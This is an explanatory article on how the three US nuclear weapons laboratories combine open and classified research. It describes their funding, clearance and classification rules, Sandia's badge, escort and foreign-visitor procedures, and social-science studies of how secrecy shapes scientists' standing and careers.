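# Open and Classified Research on One Campus at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia

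## The three laboratories and the rules of secrecy they work under

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the three US national laboratories that design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Much of what their staff know is classified, meaning that the law restricts it to people who have both a clearance and a reason to see it. Research that uses classified information takes place at the same sites as open research, which is unclassified work intended for publication or for use with outside partners. The laboratories publish in ordinary scientific journals, let outside scientists use some of their instruments, and employ students and researchers without security clearances.

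Los Alamos is the oldest of the three. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, opened it in 1943 on a mesa in northern New Mexico. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *About the Lab* lists designing and producing nuclear weapons first among the laboratory's roles. According to the laboratory's agenda for 2026, four of the seven weapon systems that the United States keeps on alert are Los Alamos designs: the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads.

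Livermore, in California, followed in 1952. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence led the effort to found it. They wanted to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb and give the designers at Los Alamos a competitor, according to *Lawrence Livermore Lab*, a page by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. Sandia also grew out of the wartime bomb project, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Fact Sheets*, and became separate from Los Alamos in the late 1940s. The other two laboratories design the nuclear explosive, while Sandia, an engineering laboratory, develops most of what surrounds it in a finished weapon. Sandia's main site is in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and it has a smaller one next to Lawrence Livermore in California.

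The government owns the three laboratories' sites and hires a contractor to run each one under the supervision of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department. Most of the people who work there are therefore contractor employees rather than civil servants. Some of the contractors are partnerships. Livermore's includes the engineering firm Bechtel, the University of California, BWXT Technologies and Amentum, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2026). A subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia. The contractors' employees apply the government's secrecy rules from day to day.

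| Laboratory | Founded | Contractor | Employees, fiscal 2025 | Weapons share of Energy Department funding, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 1943 | Triad National Security | 16,487 | 84.6% |
| Livermore | 1952 | Lawrence Livermore National Security | 9,340 | 86.7% |
| Sandia | Late 1940s | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | 16,320 | 84.2% |

The staff numbers come from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026), Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab at a Glance* (2025) and Sandia National Laboratories' website. They exclude outside contractors, of whom Los Alamos had 1,378. The funding shares are calculated from the sums Congress voted for fiscal 2026, listed in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026).

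Those shares cover only money from the Energy Department. Other agencies are also large customers, especially at Sandia, where the Defense Department paid for $1.36 billion of the $5.77 billion total in fiscal 2025. Nuclear deterrence was 64.8% of Sandia's work that year when measured against funding from all sources, and the comparable share at Livermore was about 64%. The trend is towards weapons, and the president's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise the weapons share of Energy Department money to between 88% and 89% at all three laboratories. It would also cut the department's basic-science funding at Los Alamos roughly in half, from $84.7 million to $43.0 million.

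The weapons budget also pays for unclassified research. Livermore's $2.3 billion for weapons in fiscal 2026 includes $518 million for inertial confinement fusion, the attempt to make hydrogen fuse by crushing small capsules of it with lasers, and much of that research appears in journals. A project's funding source therefore doesn't show whether its results are classified.

### Why weapons laboratories publish

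The laboratories do open research even though much of their money comes from weapons. People usually give three reasons: open research and weapons work share the same underlying science, open work attracts recruits, and outside criticism catches mistakes. The laboratories do not give these reasons equal weight.

The reason the laboratories state most plainly is shared science. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, weapon scientists use data from the National Ignition Facility, the giant laser behind the fusion experiments, to check their simulation codes and settle questions left over from underground nuclear tests. Other researchers use the same experiments to study whether fusion could become an energy source. Both groups need to understand the physics of very hot, very dense matter. Livermore makes a similar case for its computers. It says the Energy Department's supercomputing and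 a drug-discovery platform that combines AI and physics helped produce three cancer drug candidates now in early clinical trials, developed with the company BridgeBio Oncology and a federal cancer laboratory. Sandia National Laboratories' *Initial Security Briefing*, the leaflet for everyone who enters its sites, makes a broader claim, describing the nuclear weapons programme as the foundation for Sandia's work on other national security problems.

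This is a good argument for keeping weapon physicists and fusion physicists in one organisation, but a weaker one for letting them publish, because a laboratory could in principle do all its fusion research in secret and still benefit from the overlap. The case for publication has to rest on the other two reasons.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Managing for the Future* (2026) lists hiring and keeping talented people as a top priority, and about 70% of the laboratory's staff have ten years of service or less. A laboratory with that much turnover depends on a steady supply of young scientists. Livermore had 307 postdoctoral researchers at the year's peak in fiscal 2025 and hosted 657 graduate students. Sandia had 376 postdoctoral researchers and more than a thousand students. It is reasonable to infer that open research helps the laboratories recruit, though they do not say so themselves.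 A postdoctoral position lasts a few years, and someone who cannot publish during it has little to show the next employer.

The usual scientific argument for publication can also be made for weapons laboratories. Many more qualified people can read a published result than a secret one, so errors in methods shared by open and classified work should be found sooner. Los Alamos comes close to making this argument in the notice it attaches to papers it releases, such as Piccolo (2021), in *Physical Lab Security*. The laboratory says there that it "strongly supports academic freedom and a researcher's right to publish", and that it does not guarantee a publication's technical correctness, which in effect leaves readers to judge it. This is a commitment to researchers, not a claim that weapons work improves when outsiders criticise the science beneath it. That claim is plausible but needs its own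 evidence.

### What the rules protect

Information at the laboratories falls into three broad kinds. The first is available to anyone once reviewers have cleared it for release. At Sandia, even material meant for Congress goes through that review.

The second kind is controlled unclassified information, which only some people may have because of a law, regulation or government-wide policy. Technical data under export control is a typical example. Sandia National Laboratories allows its release only to people who are authorised and have a "lawful governmental purpose". Older documents may carry the marking "Official Use Only", which Sandia no longer applies but still honours. This kind is easy to overlook, but it matters a great deal to anyone working with outside partners, because a document that contains no nuclear secrets may still be unfit to send to a colleague at a university.

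Classified information is the third kind, and the government sorts it by level and by category. The level depends on the harm that disclosure would do: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. There are four categories, based on subject.

- Restricted Data covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and related information.
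- Formerly Restricted Data mostly concerns the military use of the weapons, such as how many there are and where. The name misleads: the information has left the first category, but it remains classified.
- Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information concerns other countries' nuclear programmes.
- National Security Information takes in the rest, from military plans to intelligence.

The Energy Department grants two clearances, Q and L, and Q gives wider access. The following table, from Sandia's briefing, shows what holders of each clearance can access.

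| Category | Top Secret | Secret | Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Q only | Q only | Q and L |
| Formerly Restricted Data | Q only | Q and L | Q and L |
| Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information | Q only | Q and L | Q and L |
| National Security Information | Q only | Q and L | Q and L |

The special status of nuclear weapons changes only one entry in the table, the one for Secret Restricted Data. Top Secret requires a Q clearance in every row, and an L clearance is enough for anything Confidential. Someone with an L clearance may read a Secret document about military plans if they have a reason to, but not one about the design of a warhead. This restriction matters more to a weapons laboratory than the others in the table, and it is why someone with only an L clearance cannot participate fully in weapon design.

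Los Alamos National Laboratory's *80 years of nuclear secrets* (2023) describes a central Classification Office and many derivative classifiers spread through the technical groups. These trained employees apply decisions the government has already made, using official guides to determine whether a document or result is classified and at what level. A scientist at Sandia who produces something that might be classified must mark and protect it as classified until a derivative classifier has reviewed it.

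To read classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a need to know, which means that the person's task must require the information. A Sandia engineer with a Q clearance, for example, may walk without an escort into a limited area, the part of a site where classified work goes on. To enter a vault-type room, a more tightly guarded space for classified material, the engineer must also be on that room's access list or be escorted by someone who is entitled to enter. The clearance means that the government trusts the engineer with Top Secret weapon data, but it does not establish that the engineer's work requires the contents of the room.

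The department revised its operating directives for the laboratories in August 2026 to remove outdated and duplicate requirements. It said the changes would not compromise established security protocols (Edwards, 2026, *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives*). The basic scheme of requiring both a clearance and a need to know grew out of a dispute long before these directives existed.

### Badges, seminars and a fence

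General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, believed in compartmentalization, under which each worker would know only what the job required. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, the first director of Los Alamos, wanted the people designing the bomb to talk to one another because their problems overlapped.

Edward Condon, a physicist who had come as Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned because of the quarrel on 26 April 1943, when the laboratory was only weeks old. According to the historical article *Here's your damned organization chart*, Condon thought the security arrangements would cut Los Alamos off from the other project sites, even though its work had to fit with theirs. He told Oppenheimer that compartmentalization meant "trying to do an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back."

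Part of the resulting compromise was a system of badges that showed how much a person might know. *Guarding Science* (Piccolo, 2022), the laboratory's own account, written by one of its archivists, lists three types. A round white button with a blue pass marked the highest clearance and went to scientific and administrative staff and their secretaries. Steam plant operators wore round bronze buttons, and official visitors wore oblong white ones. The Nuclear Museum instead describes red and blue badges for construction workers and junior engineers, whose work was strictly compartmentalised. Its account covers the whole Manhattan Project, which may explain some of the difference. Both accounts give the highest clearance to a white badge, and the museum adds that its holders at Los Alamos could attend the lectures in which Oppenheimer reviewed the project's progress and unsolved problems.

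According to a history by the Department of Energy, the laboratory set up a technical colloquium that soon met every week, and Groves complained that it ranged too widely over the project. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit staff scientists but not technicians. Groves then forbade discussion of production schedules, and of engineering details at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project was enriching uranium, and at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. This restricted information that Los Alamos needed, including how much uranium the bomb's designers would get and when.

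Oppenheimer also took secrecy seriously, and circulated his own memo on the importance of guarding classified information. Even inside the laboratory, a white badge did not give its holder access to every file. A group leader could give someone access to particular pieces of secret information, but general access required a written recommendation from a division leader. The library kept a list of who could see which secret documents. Oppenheimer won a wide circle of colleagues the freedom to discuss the whole problem with each other, but not with outsiders. These colleagues had all passed a background check and worked behind a guarded fence.

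The fence was nearly ten feet high and ran around the town as well as the laboratory, so residents noticed it more than anything else. Soldiers checked passes at the gates day and night, and people also needed a badge to enter the technical areas. Families had to register their travel plans, and they received their mail through a post office box instead of a town address. The outer fence had a hole in it, and Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at the laboratory, liked to leave by the gate, come back in through the hole and leave by the gate again, until the sergeant on duty noticed that he had never seen Feynman enter.

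After the war, Los Alamos residents could travel freely again and take photographs in town, though not in the technical areas, and outsiders could visit by invitation. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the laboratory in 1947, kept the town fence but replaced the soldiers with civilian guards. Oak Ridge had lost its fence by 1949. The commission considered removing the one at Los Alamos in the early 1950s but left it in place because the laboratory was developing the hydrogen bomb and the Cold War was tense.

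Los Alamos opened to the public on 18 February 1957, after the government concluded that guarding the town cost too much. Some residents objected because they had grown used to living behind a gate and worried about the safety of their children and grandmothers. Guards and badge checks remained only at the technical areas. The clearance system hardly changed, and Ellen McGehee, a historian at the laboratory, told Piccolo that the post-war differences were mostly in the look of the badges.

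## Who may go where at Sandia

Anyone may walk into a few buildings at Sandia's Albuquerque site, but the checks get stricter closer to the classified work. Los Alamos made a similar arrangement in 1957, when it opened its town but kept guards at the technical areas. Most of the Sandia site lies inside Kirtland Air Force Base. According to Sandia's *Visiting Sandia New Mexico*, permission to enter the base is separate from permission to enter the laboratory, and the employee who invites a visitor is responsible for both.

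### Areas and people

Sandia divides its premises into four kinds of area. General access areas are the most open. Some are public during opening hours, and the others require a badge. A property protection area, which is meant to prevent theft of or damage to government property, requires a badge but no clearance. To enter a limited area, where classified work goes on, staff present a badge and type a personal number, and the system checks that their clearance is high enough. A vault-type room also has high-security locks and an intrusion alarm.

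The table below is based on Sandia's one-page guide *Who and What Can Go Where?* (2023). The row for foreign nationals comes from the initial briefing that Sandia gives everyone who enters its sites.

| Person | Public general access area | Non-public general access area | Property protection area | Limited area | Vault-type room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared, with a badge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | On the access list, or with an escort |
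| Uncleared, with a badge | Yes | Yes | Yes | With an escort | With an escort |
| No badge (including children) | Yes | Approved events only | Normally no | Normally no | No |
| Uncleared foreign national | Security plan may be required | Approved plan and escort | Approved plan and escort | Approved plan and escort | No |

Outside the limited area, clearance makes no difference to where a US citizen with a badge may go. An uncleared chemist can work in a property protection area for years without an escort. A foreign national faces restrictions much sooner, starting at the door of an ordinary building that requires a badge, and cannot enter a vault-type room even with an escort.

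Foreign nationals cannot expect to get a clearance, because the Energy Department processes clearances only for US citizens. An uncleared American, however, may be waiting for a decision. Sandia National Laboratories' *Non-Possessing Subcontractor Security Requirements Plan* (2025) covers outside companies whose staff need clearances to work at Sandia. It lets staff who are awaiting a decision start work on an uncleared badge and exchange it once the department grants the clearance.

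### Badges

A badge shows the holder's photograph and clearance status. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *SEC150* (2023), the security briefing for people who hold or are applying for a clearance, the most common badge at Sandia is a federal credential issued by the Energy Department. People without one carry a local badge, valid only at particular sites. Uncleared foreign nationals have bright red local badges, which make their status visible to everyone nearby and may affect both security and their standing among colleagues.

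A badge does not always show what its holder is allowed to see. Someone with an interim clearance has a badge that looks the same as a regular Q badge, but is not allowed to see certain kinds of classified information and must tell colleagues about the limits. Some parts of the Energy Department also issue uncleared people federal credentials that show no clearance level. Sandia National Laboratories advises staff not to let in anyone whose face or badge they don't recognise.

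Everyone must present a badge at every gate and door, even when walking in a group. Sandia bans vouching, which means letting another person through on one's own authority. People may hold a door open if everyone who follows uses the badge reader. The badge reader checks whether a person's authorisation has lapsed, which even a longtime colleague may not know.

In 2011, a subcontractor's employee who repeatedly lost a badge got the first replacement at once, but waited three working days for the second and seven for the third (Wood, Lawson and Sanchez, 2011, *Personnel Security Badge Office*). The current rules still allow Sandia to delay a temporary badge after repeated losses.

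### Escorts

An uncleared person in a limited area must stay with an escort at all times. The escort must be a US citizen who has the right clearance and knows the area's safety and security rules. One escort can take up to eight uncleared people. The escort wears a red and black card marked "E" and the others wear cards marked "U", along with their badges, so that anyone nearby can tell that uncleared people are present and who is escorting them.

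An escort who has to leave must first find a replacement who agrees to take over. Sandia describes escorting as an additional responsibility and tells staff not to do it if they are uncomfortable with it. This is sensible, since the escort has to control where the group goes, but it means an uncleared researcher depends on colleagues' goodwill and free time.

Uncleared people need an escort in limited areas, and the rules don't allow managers to avoid much of this work by getting everyone cleared. Sandia National Laboratories forbids managers to request clearances for subcontractors' staff as a personal convenience, to get around access controls, or in anticipation of unspecified classified work. The aim is to avoid needless expense and intrusion into people's private lives.

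### Security plans for foreign nationals

An uncleared foreign national needs an approved security plan before entering Sandia's sites, using its networks or receiving nonpublic information. The plan lists the locations, hosts and approved escorts. Sandia National Laboratories' *Uncleared Foreign Nationals* extends the requirement to lawful permanent residents, but US citizens who also hold another citizenship don't need a plan. The requirement also applies off site, for example when a Sandia scientist works with a foreign colleague at a university.

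Open research is not automatically exempt. A foreign collaborator may be able to do without a plan, but only if the work meets all of these conditions:

- Sandia has approved all of it for unlimited public release.
- None of it takes place on Sandia's premises.
- It is not part of a Laboratory Directed Research and Development project, the scheme through which the laboratory funds research of its own choosing.
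- The results are open and can appear in the published literature.
- The collaborator uses no Sandia computer system except one designated network.

A foreign postdoc therefore needs a plan to work in a Sandia building, even if all their results are publishable. The plan controls what the postdoc might come across there, and the secrecy of their own project is only one consideration.

Sandia asks for 5 to 60 days' notice, depending mainly on the person's citizenship and the access requested. It may also ask for a curriculum vitae that accounts for all employment over the past ten years, or since age 18, without gaps. Only a US citizen on Sandia's workforce may submit the request.

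The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (March 2026) sets the current department-wide rules. A US citizen must decide whether to approve each foreign national's access, after a review that includes a check against a list of risky technologies. An approval lasts at most two years if the person comes from a country on the department's sensitive list, will work on a sensitive subject, or needs to enter an area more restricted than a property protection area. Otherwise the limit is four years. Public events are exempt, so a foreign national may attend a public lecture without a plan. A legal ban on citizens of four countries overrides this procedure.

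### Phones

The phone rules depend more on who employs a person than on that person's clearance. In a limited area, members of Sandia's workforce, including contractors, may carry their own phones only outdoors and in common areas such as hallways and break rooms, with Bluetooth and Wi-Fi off. They may also take Sandia-managed phones into offices, but must put them in approved storage before a classified conversation begins. Sandia bans all mobile devices from what it calls Secure Space, which includes vault-type rooms, classified conference rooms and places where people process classified information.

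Sandia National Laboratories' *SNL Visitor "Pre-Visit" Security Checklist* (2026) bars visitors from bringing phones, smartwatches, earbuds or fitness trackers into a limited area, even if they are cleared and come from another national laboratory. It makes an exception for guests of the government's own field office at Sandia. A weapon designer from Los Alamos with a Q clearance therefore has to leave a phone outside, while an uncleared Sandia postdoc under escort may, as the rules are worded, keep one in the hallway.

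This looks backwards if a clearance measures trust. It makes more sense if the worry is the device, since a phone can record or transmit without its owner's knowledge, but that is also true of employees' phones. Perhaps Sandia treats its own workforce differently because it trains them in the rules and can more easily hold them to account.

Medical devices with electronics need a technical evaluation before they enter a limited area, and users should request it at least 30 days ahead. A US citizen's unclassified visit needs only five working days' notice, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Requesting Access (Cleared or Uncleared) for a Visitor*, so the evaluation can take longer to arrange than the visit.

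### A meeting and a laboratory tour

Suppose an engineer with a Q clearance and an uncleared postdoc, both US citizens employed by Sandia in Albuquerque, want to meet a scientist from a foreign university who is not a citizen of any of the four banned countries. They plan to talk in a property protection area and then look at an unclassified experiment in a limited area.

The Sandia staff must start at least 30 days before the visit, the minimum notice for a foreign national who needs to enter the air base. The postdoc can submit the request, since the rule requires citizenship, not a clearance. The request must cover both buildings, because a foreign visitor may enter only those in the plan. It is too late to add the experiment on the morning of the visit. The hosts also name the engineer as an escort. The scientist supplies immigration documents and, if asked, a full curriculum vitae.

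On the day, the scientist shows a passport and visa papers and collects a badge. Depending on the scientist's nationality, the host may have to accompany the scientist onto the base and stay throughout. The engineer and the postdoc enter the meeting on their own badges, and the scientist enters with an escort. The engineer can't discuss classified work with either of them. The postdoc may also be allowed to hear some unclassified technical data that the scientist can't, because sharing export-controlled information with a foreign national requires authorisation.

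Before the tour, the scientist has to leave any phone or watch behind. Sandia National Laboratories' *Visitor Information*, written for people attending a meeting in a gated area, recommends leaving devices in the car because there is no storage outside the turnstile. The engineer and the postdoc may carry their own phones as far as the hallway, but must put them in approved storage before entering the laboratory.

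The engineer puts on the "E" card and the other two put on "U" cards. Inside, the three stay together, and anyone working nearby has to keep classified papers and screens out of their sight. If the engineer is called away, any suitably cleared citizen who agrees can escort the postdoc, but only an escort named in the plan can take charge of the scientist. If the experiment is in a vault-type room, the scientist can't see it. The postdoc can go in with an escort, and the engineer needs to be on the room's list or have an escort too.

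The main burden is time. The host does the paperwork, and the engineer has to watch two people during the tour while explaining an experiment. The scientist waits a month and provides a detailed personal history. The postdoc loses little time that day but will need an escort on every later trip into the limited area. If the experiment moved to a property protection area, the postdoc, who is American, would no longer need an escort. The move would help the scientist much less, because the scientist would still need the plan and the escort.

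Paid escorts can do some of the escorting. Banda Group International supplies escorts with Q clearances for uncleared workers, visitors and vendors at two projects in Technical Area 55, the plutonium site at Los Alamos, according to its *Security Escort Services, Los Alamos National Laboratory*. Using dedicated escorts there spares the technical staff but makes the expense easier to see.

### Differences between the sites

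Sandia's California site is next to Lawrence Livermore, but Sandia keeps visitors' phones out, while Livermore allows them and relies on visitors not to use the cameras. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Livermore Site Access*, part of the guide for outside users of its fusion laser, permits outside computers and electronic devices in limited areas unless a sign forbids them. Visitors need a permit to use a camera or recorder, including one in a phone, and may not take Bluetooth headsets into limited-area buildings.

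Cleared staff can move between the laboratories fairly easily. Energy Department employees with the federal credential can register online before travelling to any of eight NNSA sites, including all three laboratories, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Badging*. They must still have a need to know, and a vault-type room at Livermore requires separate authorisation. Sandia does not accept uncleared federal credentials and treats their holders as visitors. Foreign nationals wait longer than US citizens at both Sandia sites. The California site asks US citizens for three days' notice and foreign nationals for four to six weeks, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *SNL/CA Badging Information*.

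These differences may grow. In August 2026 the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* replaced eight security orders with a system in which each site writes a plan for its own risks and a federal official approves it. A laboratory whose contract contains the older requirements must still follow them until the department changes the contract, so the new order does not by itself change the rules for entry.

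## Clearance and standing among laboratory staff

Entry rules determine which rooms a person may use at a weapons laboratory, but not how colleagues regard that person. Most of the public evidence on standing comes from a few social scientists who interviewed weapons scientists or worked alongside them between the 1980s and the early 2000s.

Staff differ in three ways that are easy to confuse: whether they hold a clearance, whether they work on weapons or on something else, such as fusion energy, and whether they are US citizens or foreign nationals. The groups overlap, because a weapon designer must have a clearance and a foreign national can almost never get one. But a physicist with a Q clearance may publish most of their work, and an uncleared American may be weeks away from getting a badge that gives access to the limited area.

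### Gusterson at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who wrote one of the fullest accounts of life at a weapons laboratory, began as an opponent of its work. He had campaigned in San Francisco for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the arms race. The campaign sent him to a high school to debate Tom Ramos, a Livermore weapon designer, and he was shocked to find that he liked Ramos (interview in Dreifus 2002, *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*). Gusterson dropped a plan to do his doctoral research in Africa and moved to the town of Livermore in 1987 (MIT News, *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*). His book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) is based on two and a half years of fieldwork there.

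Gusterson gained access to laboratory staff through a weapons designer there, the father of a Stanford undergraduate. He drove over one evening to ask whether the research was feasible, and the designer spent three hours telling his own life story. After that, Gusterson asked each person he interviewed to suggest others. He shared housing with laboratory employees, went to churches, bars and a singles group, and ate lunch in the laboratory's cafeteria.

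Yee (1998) pointed out in a review, also titled *Nuclear Rites*, that secrecy forced Gusterson to rely on interviews instead of taking part in the work. He learned how scientists described life in the classified areas but could not watch how they treated one another there. His chain of referrals also began with a designer, so it probably led him to more designers than technicians or uncleared students. He did let some of his subjects respond, and the book ends with fourteen pages of comments by nine of them, including laboratory workers, local church leaders and anti-nuclear activists.

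Gusterson treats the investigation for a Q clearance as a rite of passage, a ceremony that moves someone from one social position to another. The newcomer waits while officials look into their life, then gains access to places and conversations closed to most people. According to another review, MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), the checks strengthened Livermore scientists' pride in their skill, knowledge and patriotism by emphasising that they belonged to a select group. The checks also led scientists to police their own behaviour, for example by staying away from peace activists' meetings.

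*Working with Secrets*, published by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for nuclear disarmament, reprints Gusterson's main claim about secrecy. He argues that secrecy makes scientists loyal to their own group and subjects them to vague surveillance, which they may come to carry out on themselves. It also sets them apart as a "privileged but somewhat isolated elite". He adds that the laboratory applied its rules quite unevenly and that scientists interpreted them differently, so the claim describes a tendency.

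Some of the privilege came from the job rather than the clearance. Livermore scientists had excellent equipment, which one of them called "the ultimate toy shop", and many were glad to avoid writing grant proposals and competing for permanent university posts. A well-funded open laboratory could offer most of that. The clearance also admitted them to a group that knew things other people were not allowed to know.

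The isolation extended to scientists' home lives. One wife learned what her husband was working on only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Gusterson told Dreifus that he often found emotional distance in the scientists' marriages and that secrecy could cause a lot of pain, but he also attributed some of the distance to the temperament of physicists. Interviews at one laboratory can't separate the two causes. The MIT Technology Review critic gave some support to his broader picture, naming three other books on nuclear weapons sites, including the critic's own, that describe a similar sense of a world apart.

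### Cleared and uncleared staff

Gusterson's interviews are better evidence that cleared staff felt set apart from the public than that they looked down on uncleared colleagues. Laura McNamara, another anthropologist, was in a better position to observe attitudes toward uncleared colleagues. She came to Los Alamos as a doctoral student in 1997, went through the orientation for new employees and spent six years there as a researcher.

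In *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), McNamara describes the steps that turn a newcomer into a full member of the laboratory. The newcomer gets a basic badge, spends time "in exile from the classified world", undergoes a federal investigation and finally receives a clearance. Newcomers also learn that access to secrets makes them targets for the country's enemies and that they are personally responsible for protecting what they know. McNamara's account supports Gusterson's with a closer view of a second laboratory, but it is not fully independent because McNamara quotes Gusterson's book in this passage.

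A historian who worked on a classified project at Los Alamos in 1994 has described being kept outside the fence while waiting for a Q clearance. The historian's supervisor and secretary both had offices in a building the historian could not enter. One August afternoon the secretary called to say that the clearance had arrived. The historian was to pick up a new badge, meet the supervisor at the gate of the main Administration Building and move to an office "behind the fence".

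Waiting times for clearances varied. Debra Rosenthal, a political scientist at the University of New Mexico, studied weapons scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia for her 1990 book *At the Heart of the Bomb*. She reported that all regular staff and technicians had to get a Q clearance, which usually took up to six months after hiring. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's later *EES Student Handbook*, for students in earth and environmental sciences, an L clearance could take several months and a Q clearance longer. The student's group leader had to start the process.

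If Rosenthal is right that every regular employee eventually got a Q clearance, then most people were uncleared only for a time, and those without clearances at any moment would have been mainly new, temporary or foreign. New and temporary staff have lower standing in most workplaces, so it is hard to say how much of the exile came from lacking a clearance and how much from being new or temporary.

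More recent evidence suggests that researchers need more than a clearance to win colleagues' respect. In 2019 a panel visited all three laboratories and talked to more than 90 researchers. Researchers at two of them complained that others took about five years to accept them as fully capable members of staff, according to the National Academies' *Report 4 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2020). That is far longer than the usual wait for a clearance. But the panel did not link the delay to clearances or compare cleared and uncleared staff.

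Lacking a clearance reduces a person's job prospects. Wilson (2001), in *Marking the Enemy, Marking the Other*, wrote that people at Los Alamos who could not get or keep one had "substantially limited" chances of employment and promotion. Wilson, who worked in the laboratory's statistics group, gave no figures, but many posts there require a clearance, and an uncleared person cannot fill them however good their science is or whatever their colleagues think of them.

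It is harder to tell whether the badge itself changes how people behave. In 2019 Martin Pfeiffer, a doctoral student at the University of New Mexico, requested records of Sandia's badges since 1949, including any guidance on how staff should treat wearers of each type. NNSA released a set of files in 2022, according to Pfeiffer's *Sandia Security Badges and Badge Guides* (2019). Such guides can show what Sandia told its employees to do at a door, but not whether an employee with a Q badge listened less carefully to someone without one.

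Cleared staff did not always feel privileged. One man at Sandia told Rosenthal that when he worked on something highly classified, he had to take a bundle of papers with him to the bathroom. Cleared staff also had more ways to lose their jobs by accident than uncleared colleagues doing open research. Closing a safe but leaving its dial on the last number of the combination counted as an infraction, and so did having a radio with a built-in tape recorder in the office. According to Rosenthal, Sandia dismissed people after three infractions.

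### Classified work and scientific careers

Outside the laboratories, secret work could lower a scientist's standing. Many of the people Rosenthal interviewed said they had lost touch with mainstream research after starting classified work. One remembered his doctoral adviser warning that he would be lost to civilisation in the secret society on the hill. Others described academics who refused to send preprints (copies of papers shared before publication) to anyone doing classified research. Most interviewees regretted that their secret work did nothing to advance their disciplines.

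These disadvantages come from doing classified work rather than from holding a clearance. Someone with a Q clearance who works on an open project can publish, go to conferences and receive preprints like anyone else. The "isolated elite" is therefore only part of the cleared staff, mostly people who spend years on work they can't discuss.

A young designer in X Division, the weapon design group at Los Alamos, also complained to Rosenthal that nobody outside reviewed that work. "There's no jury," he said, and people could do very bad technical work without anyone knowing. He thought his colleagues mistook the physics of 1955 for the state of the art. Rosenthal calls him disgruntled, and he was hoping to leave, so he may have judged his colleagues harshly.

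He was wrong if he meant that nothing tested a designer's judgement. The United States was still exploding weapons under the Nevada desert, and a senior designer told McNamara that those tests did for his profession what the bar exam does for lawyers. A test could show that a design failed, but a successful test could not prove that the physics behind the design was up to date, and tests were too expensive to repeat many times. The country stopped testing in 1992, and the designer asked McNamara who would certify the experts after that.

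Rival laboratories provided another check. At the end of the Cold War, scientists at Livermore reviewed the Los Alamos design for the W88 warhead, concluded that it was unsafe and advised against building it. They were wrong, according to Washington Monthly, and people at Los Alamos took the verdict as an insult. Reviewers at a competing laboratory have a strong motive to look for mistakes, which is useful, but also a motive to find ones that aren't there. Gusterson told the magazine that the best way for him to hear what was wrong with Livermore's giant fusion laser was to ask people at Los Alamos.

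In the late 1990s X Division made its assessment of new designers more formal by setting up a two-year classified course that ended with a peer-reviewed thesis and an oral defence before senior designers. This answered part of the young designer's complaint, though the examiners came from the same small profession. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that when Gusterson returned to Livermore years later, designers told him they had great confidence in the stockpile, partly because experiments and computer codes gave consistent results and partly because designers largely agreed with one another. Agreement among people who trained each other is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers, since they may share blind spots.

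Congress had also asked the National Research Council for a broader outside review of the quality of science and engineering at the laboratories, published in 2013. The committee called the capabilities that support weapons work "healthy and vibrant" and found no quality problem that would prevent the laboratories from certifying the stockpile, according to *New report reviews science and engineering quality at national security laboratories* (2013). It warned that several problems could erode the work if ignored. The National Research Council's *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) also describes how each laboratory had broadened its research beyond weapons. This makes it hard to believe that the complaint about 1955 physics applied to the laboratories in 2013, though it doesn't show that the young designer was wrong about his own group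 more than twenty years earlier.

Secrecy also made it harder to change jobs. Scientists could not list classified projects on a public résumé, and one man told Rosenthal that the longer people stayed in weapons work, the harder it was to leave. Gusterson told MIT News that the scientists at Livermore had "really mortgaged their careers to American national defense", because they might be unable to show another employer everything they had done.

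Both researchers recorded what scientists believed about the job market, not how many tried to leave and failed. Later reports suggest that staff in at least some fields can leave. The 2020 panel found that industry competed strongly for staff, and that the laboratories had particular trouble in computer science, computer engineering and data analytics. A different National Academies report, on research into extremely hot and dense matter, called recruiting and keeping staff the "overarching challenge" for NNSA, according to Peterson (2023), in *Report Urges Renewal of High Energy Density Facilities and Workforce*. If the laboratories struggle to keep staff, some of those staff can presumably find work elsewhere. A data scientist can take general skills to a company even if their résumé omits their best project of the past ten years, but someone whose main skill is designing nuclear explosives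 has far fewer places to go.

### Weapons work and other research

During the Cold War, weapon designers had the highest standing at Los Alamos. McNamara (2002) writes in *Representing Time* that the small group in X Division had enormous power over what the weapons programmes studied, and that hundreds of other specialists might spend years preparing one of its tests. Newcomers who learned the work gradually became members of a community that McNamara calls "highly elite and specialized". The designers' rank depended on the tests as well as on secrecy, because a successful test showed colleagues that they knew what they were doing.

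Access to secrets did not protect specialists' standing, which could change quickly while the secrecy rules stayed in place. The groups that measured underground explosions were at the centre of classified work and had been among the most powerful at Los Alamos. After testing ended in 1992, the laboratory needed them much less, and recruitment collapsed. By 2000 the average age of technical staff in their division was 49, and one group had lost most of its members to retirement in four years.

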